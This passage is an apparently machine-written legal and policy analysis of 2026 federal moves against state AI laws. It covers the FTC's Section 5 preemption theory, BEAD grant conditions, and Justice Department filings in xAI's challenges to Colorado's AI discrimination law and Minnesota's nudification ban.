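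Recent Supreme Court decisions make the attempt even harder. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they also expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic and political significance.

### Does the ban on deception preempt Colorado's law?

The FTC has a better starting point than the FCC because its power clearly covers AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, including those of companies that sell AI. It is harder to show that this power lets the FTC preempt state AI laws. The FTC set out its argument in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. This is the federal proposal against Colorado's law that Stateline, a news service covering state government, reported that month.

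The FTC believes AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best output possible within technical limits. Consumers therefore expect accuracy, and a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes by a model don't count as deception. The FTC adds that a state law can't excuse deception, because a state law that requires it conflicts with federal law, which prevails. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives.

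A developer whose software ranks job applicants might worry that employers will use it in a way that discriminates against older applicants, and adjust the rankings to avoid liability in Colorado. If the developer hides the adjustment and advertises the rankings as the most accurate it can produce, the FTC could plausibly call that deceptive. But the developer can tell employers about the adjustment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC accepts this solution if the disclosure is prominent and lasting. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. A developer that makes a proper disclosure can obey both laws, so they don't directly conflict.

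The FTC could fall back on a looser form of preemption, which applies when a state law is an obstacle to the purpose of a federal one. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggested one such argument, that Colorado's law could push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully, making hidden distortion more likely. This is the FTC's best argument, but it depends on a prediction about how companies will behave, and a court may want more than that before it displaces a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

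The text of Colorado's law is another difficulty. Bullock, who thought the original law was bad, noted that it covered only "unlawful" discrimination and did not appear to require untruthful outputs. Stateline reported that Colorado had already repealed the algorithmic discrimination provision, and that the new law focuses on technology used in consequential decisions about consumers. But according to PPC Land, the FTC said in a footnote that the revised law "poses many of the same concerns" because a developer might still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product.

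In a 31 July comment from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), 21 state attorneys general asked the FTC to drop the statement. Weiser of Colorado signed it, but the attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah, the two Republicans who signed the FCC comment, did not. The 21 argued that a model has no neutral output for a state to distort, because its developer has already shaped the output by choosing the training data and adjusting the model's behaviour. They added that developers also stop models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody regards this as deception. They also thought most consumers assume that a product complies with the law.

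They also argued that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. The FTC had conceded that the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law. Bullock found no case in which the commission had used the ban on deception to preempt a state's civil rights or consumer protection law.

The comment goes too far when it claims that adjusting a model to comply with discrimination law doesn't reduce its accuracy. That is often true when the adjustment corrects for skewed data, but changing a tool to produce more equal results between groups can also make its predictions less accurate. A buyer may want to know that, so the FTC is justified in asking for disclosure.

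Some critics of state AI laws also doubted the FTC's approach. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that such laws raise free speech problems but urged the commission to show restraint about its authority. In *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026), published months earlier, Andy Jung of TechFreedom warned that the FTC had limited power to preempt state laws.

A final FTC statement could affect companies even if no court accepted the preemption theory. A company that adjusts its product for Colorado would have to consider the risk of an FTC investigation, and might leave the Colorado market or lobby the state to change its law.

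### Can Commerce withhold the broadband money?

Congress can attach conditions to the grants it gives states, including conditions on matters it might not be able to regulate directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the Court requires a condition to relate to the purpose of the grant. Under *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), Congress must also state the condition clearly, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. And Congress can't use grants to compel states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Court held that Congress had done so by threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money, often more than 10% of its budget, if it refused to expand the programme.

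In those cases Congress wrote the condition, but here the president wants an agency to add one. States can therefore first ask whether Congress gave the agency that power.

For example, the NTIA allocated Colorado $826.5 million of BEAD money in June 2023. Nationally, about half of all BEAD money will probably end up as non-deployment funds. If Colorado's split matched the national split, it would have roughly $410 million at risk, though the real figure depends on its approved plan.

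Congress set the formula for dividing BEAD money among the states and told the NTIA to review their proposals. The administration's best argument relies on the broad standard for that review, which requires a state's planned spending to serve the public interest and the purposes of the law. Trump argued in the order that a patchwork of state AI laws threatens BEAD-funded networks and the growth of AI applications that rely on them. On this view, a state that holds back AI also reduces demand for the federally funded networks.

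Brian McGrail, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, answered that the BEAD statute is about connecting places to broadband and never mentions AI. He argued that if its purposes included every application that runs on the networks, the NTIA would have power over much of the digital economy. He thought the major questions doctrine ruled that out, according to Broadband Breakfast. Bullock found it hard to imagine how a transparency law for AI companies could affect anyone's ability to lay cable.

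The states' strongest argument is that Congress did not authorize the AI condition. Their argument that the condition is unrelated to the grant's purpose is less certain, because the Supreme Court in *Dole* accepted a fairly loose link between the drinking age and highways. States can also argue that they lacked notice, because they received their allocations more than two years before Trump ordered the condition. The administration can reply that the NTIA withdrew its approval of all non-deployment spending in June 2025, so no state had a settled right to spend that money when Trump signed the order.

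Coercion is probably the states' weakest argument. A one-time loss of $410 million would be about 1% of Colorado's annual budget. That is more than the share at stake in *Dole* (under 0.5%) but far less than the share in *NFIB*. The pressure would be greater if many agencies withheld grants from the same state at once.

States have won similar cases. In 2025, after an order from Trump about sanctuary jurisdictions, the Transportation Department told grant recipients to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. In November, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause, the constitutional basis for limits on grant conditions. Another judge in the same court had ruled in September against immigration conditions on emergency management grants. These decisions are encouraging for states, but they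 come from trial judges and don't bind other courts.

A BEAD case would also be harder to win. Congress exempted the NTIA's decisions on the programme from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a state probably couldn't argue that a refusal was arbitrary. Bullock explained that in suits under the BEAD statute, judges can overturn the agency's decisions only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that this rule doesn't apply to claims that the agency exceeded its power or violated the Constitution. Courts sometimes agree, but the exception is narrow.

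Appeals courts have also disagreed about how much wording like "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" protects an executive order. In 2002 the appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld President Bush's order on labour agreements in federally funded construction, partly because he had told agencies to act only as the law permitted. In 2018 the appeals court for the western states ruled that similar wording didn't save Trump's first order against sanctuary cities, and that he couldn't withhold federal money from them without authorisation from Congress.

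States may do better to challenge the BEAD notice itself than to wait until they are refused funding. In an August 2025 emergency ruling on cancelled health research grants, the Supreme Court indicated that claims over the grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money, but it left a challenge to the underlying guidance in an ordinary federal court. A notice that named particular states would also help those states show an imminent injury.

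Even a weak threat can influence a legislature. Bullock quoted two conservative commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had argued during the 2025 moratorium fight that rich states like California could do without BEAD money while small, rural conservative states needed it. The threat to withhold it may therefore work best on states whose leaders already agree with Trump on most things.

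Section 5's instruction to other agencies could affect far more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. Most of the statutes that authorize these grants have nothing to do with AI, so states could make the same argument about authority as they would for BEAD. But Bullock warned that some of the statutes may let an agency refuse a grant for almost any reason, and states would lose their best argument for those grants.

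## What happened when the Justice Department went to court?

In 2026, the Justice Department opposed state AI laws in two lawsuits that Elon Musk's xAI had filed. It joined the first, against Colorado, as a full party. In the second, against Minnesota, it only gave the court its views. No judge appears to have decided whether either law is constitutional. Colorado's legislature replaced its law before it took effect, and a federal appeals court put Minnesota's on hold without giving reasons.

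### What Colorado's 2024 law required

SB24-205, which Colorado enacted in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made decisions about matters like jobs, housing, loans and education, or were a substantial factor in them. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A company might be liable even for discrimination it had not meant to cause.

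Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a note from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and tell consumers when a system was used to make a decision about them. The law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

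### The lawsuit and the pause

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. The law was due to take effect on 30 June. The company claimed that it violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

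That same day, all three parties asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. Weiser said he would not write rules under the law until the legislative session ended in mid-May. According to the joint motion, which StateScoop quoted, he also did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished the rules. xAI agreed to wait until then before asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would block the law while the case continued.

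On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung issued an order protecting companies from investigation and penalties for any alleged violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). But Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted both the intervention and the pause on 24 April. The two judges may have signed separate orders.

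Colorado had agreed to the pause, and no judge had weighed the constitutional claims. *Colorado AI law in flux*, from the law firm McDermott, described the pause as a federal court blocking enforcement, which makes it sound as if the state lost. Weiser also gave up little, because the law was not yet in force, he had already told Congress in 2025 that it needed work, and legislators might replace it within weeks.

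### Did the law force companies to discriminate?

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires states to treat people equally under the law. If a state treats people differently because of race, courts presume it has acted unconstitutionally and demand a compelling reason.

The department argued that Colorado's law "compels discrimination". Suppose a lender's model has no data on race but approves white applicants more often than Black applicants. The lender and the developer might both be liable for the gap. In the department's view, they would have to check the results by race and adjust them to avoid liability, which means treating some applicants differently because of their race. The department argued that the state could not lawfully do that itself, so it should not be able to make a company do it.

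Some Supreme Court justices have had similar worries. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned New Haven's decision to throw out a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Court ruled against the city under federal employment law. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would one day have to decide whether laws against unintended unequal effects are compatible with equal protection. The Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions strengthened the department's argument.

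Colorado's best answer is that a company can reduce unequal effects without using race to decide anyone's application. A lender could drop a factor, such as postcode, that closely tracks race but does little to predict repayment. Federal law has made employers liable for unjustified unequal effects since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and the Supreme Court accepted similar claims about housing in 2015, though it warned against rules that push companies towards quotas. Colorado also required only reasonable care, not equal results. Because the department challenged the duty before anyone had enforced it, showing that some developers might respond by discriminating would not have been enough. Colorado probably had the better case under existing precedent, but the current Court might be willing to change it.

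The department also argued that the diversity exemption "authorizes discrimination" by letting companies discriminate deliberately for a purpose the state likes. It could have cited *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California measure because it encouraged private racial discrimination in housing. Colorado could have replied that advertising a job more widely is different from choosing among applicants by race, and that other discrimination laws still applied to exempt systems. The exemption was easier to attack than the main duty, but winning on it might have achieved little, because a court could have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the law in force.

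Neither argument relied on interstate commerce or preemption, the two grounds Trump named in the order. Cooper and colleagues noted that the department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. An equal protection claim fits only the order's catch-all for laws that are unlawful on other grounds.

The department may have made this choice for a practical reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the US Attorney General join a private lawsuit about equal protection if it concerns race, sex or certain other characteristics and is of general public importance. Because xAI had already made an equal protection claim, the department could join the case without showing that Colorado had harmed the federal government. The Act does not allow this for a claim about interstate commerce.

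The choice also suited the administration's politics. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Harmeet Dhillon, who led its Civil Rights Division, as saying it was illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Brett Shumate of the Civil Division said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results", which was closer to the objection in the executive order.

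### Did it violate free speech?

xAI's First Amendment claim was that the law compelled speech, favoured some content and viewpoints over others, and burdened the speech of people who use AI. A developer can argue that a model's output is speech and that a duty to prevent discriminatory output changes what it may publish. It can add that a state which exempts efforts to increase diversity has taken a side in a political dispute.

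The state's best reply is that the law regulated decisions. Rejecting someone's loan application is conduct, even if software expresses the rejection as a score. The Supreme Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. This reply is good for tools that rank applicants, but it would have been weaker if the state had tried to apply the law to ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

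The disclosure duties were harder to defend. States can usually require businesses to state plain facts about their products, but a developer's account of how its system might discriminate is partly a judgment on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Musk's social media company, against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. In December 2025 xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law on the disclosure of training data. The trial judge refused to block that law and xAI appealed, according to Cooper and colleagues. California may have had more success defending AB 2013 because training data is a more factual subject.

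### What replaced the law?

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is narrower than the law it replaced and focuses on transparency, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Developers' disclosures | Training and discrimination risks | Categories of training data, intended uses, known limitations and risks |
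| Deployers' internal work | Risk programme and impact assessments | Compliance records, kept for three years |
| Notice that a company is using AI | Yes | Yes |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, human review where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |

An employer that uses software to rank applicants will therefore have to tell them so. If it rejects someone, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong personal data and have a trained person reconsider the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires that this person have the authority to overrule the software and not simply defer to it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, so rejected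 applicants cannot sue under it.

The new law also excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content, if they are not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and their terms prohibit such use. This exclusion would cover much of what people do with Grok.

The replacement law removed both provisions the department had challenged: the duty to prevent unequal effects and the diversity exemption. In July, the FTC raised a much narrower objection to the new law.

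It isn't clear what became of the lawsuit. A court would probably treat the claims against the old law as moot, because that law will never take effect. xAI could amend its complaint to challenge the new disclosure duties. Weiser's promise not to enforce the old law also covered any replacement, but only until the new rules are finished. The legislature told the state attorney general to adopt those rules by 1 January 2027.

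The administration can fairly count the repeal as a success, though it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed. Legislators had convened several task forces on the law before they replaced it, according to Vivek's *Summary of Legislation* (2026), and both Polis and Weiser had criticised it. But after failing to agree on a rewrite for nearly two years, legislators finished one within three weeks of the department's intervention. The approaching June deadline may explain some of that speed, but the court's pause had already made the deadline less urgent, so the lawsuit probably helped.

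### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. The state can seek penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

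xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's Democratic attorney general, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad restriction on speech. Its strongest point is that a company can be liable whether or not it knew about an image or tried to prevent it. xAI bans such images and says Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against them, but a user who got past the protections could still expose it to a penalty. A cautious company might respond by blocking lawful pictures too. xAI planned to suspend features in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Critics of the law were not limited to Musk's allies. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argued that it had real problems and was not narrowly tailored, even for readers who disliked both Musk and nudification apps.

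The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban. The department argued that the law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). It did not ask the judge to grant the injunction xAI wanted.

A state law is not invalid just because it goes further than federal law. The main federal statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Minnesota regulates the tools that make the images. The federal Act could still help xAI, because a court that applies strict First Amendment review will ask whether a narrower law would have worked, and the Act is an obvious candidate.

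Ellison replied that xAI was asking the court to strike down the whole law before anyone had enforced it. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a company bringing such a challenge must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that xAI had in effect conceded that many applications were lawful. In a motion to dismiss, Ellison added that xAI had no relevant free speech interest of its own and could not sue on behalf of its users, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). His *Moody* argument is strong because much of what the law covers, especially sexual images of children, has little or no constitutional protection. His claim that xAI has no speech interest is less certain because courts have not settled how the First Amendment applies to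 companies that build AI tools.

On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, but he did not decide the free speech question. He found that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, which suggested it did not really fear irreparable harm. He also thought the public interest favoured the state "steeply", according to CBS News. A few days later he refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.

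On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted the suspension that Frank had refused, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The judges may have doubted that the law was constitutional, since courts normally consider an appeal's chance of success before they grant a suspension. They may also have disagreed with Frank about harm, because the Supreme Court has long treated even a brief loss of free speech rights as irreparable. The order does not show how much weight they gave to the department's filing.

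The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. Minnesota's law protects both, and the state says it adopted the ban partly because of the amount of child sexual abuse material that tools like Grok's generate. The department had no obligation to take part in the case over this law, but it chose to file on xAI's side. It did not ask the court to block the law, and it could consistently support punishing people who publish such images while objecting to a broad rule for toolmakers. Even so, other states with child-safety laws for AI have good reason not to rely on the assurance.

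### Has the administration sued a state itself?

The Justice Department joined the Colorado case in April 2026 and filed its own complaint. In June, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no sign of having gone to court over a state AI law. Taken literally, the report was wrong, but it makes more sense if it referred only to lawsuits the administration had started. The intervention's connection to the order was also easy to miss, because the department's announcement mentioned neither the order nor the Task Force. Cooper and colleagues still thought the intervention could well have resulted from the order, which had singled out Colorado's law.

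The department does not appear to have sued any state over an AI law by early December 2026. It also seems to have filed nothing in other cases about such laws since the August statement on Minnesota. A short filing in an obscure case could have gone unnoticed, but a new federal suit against a state would almost certainly have made the news.
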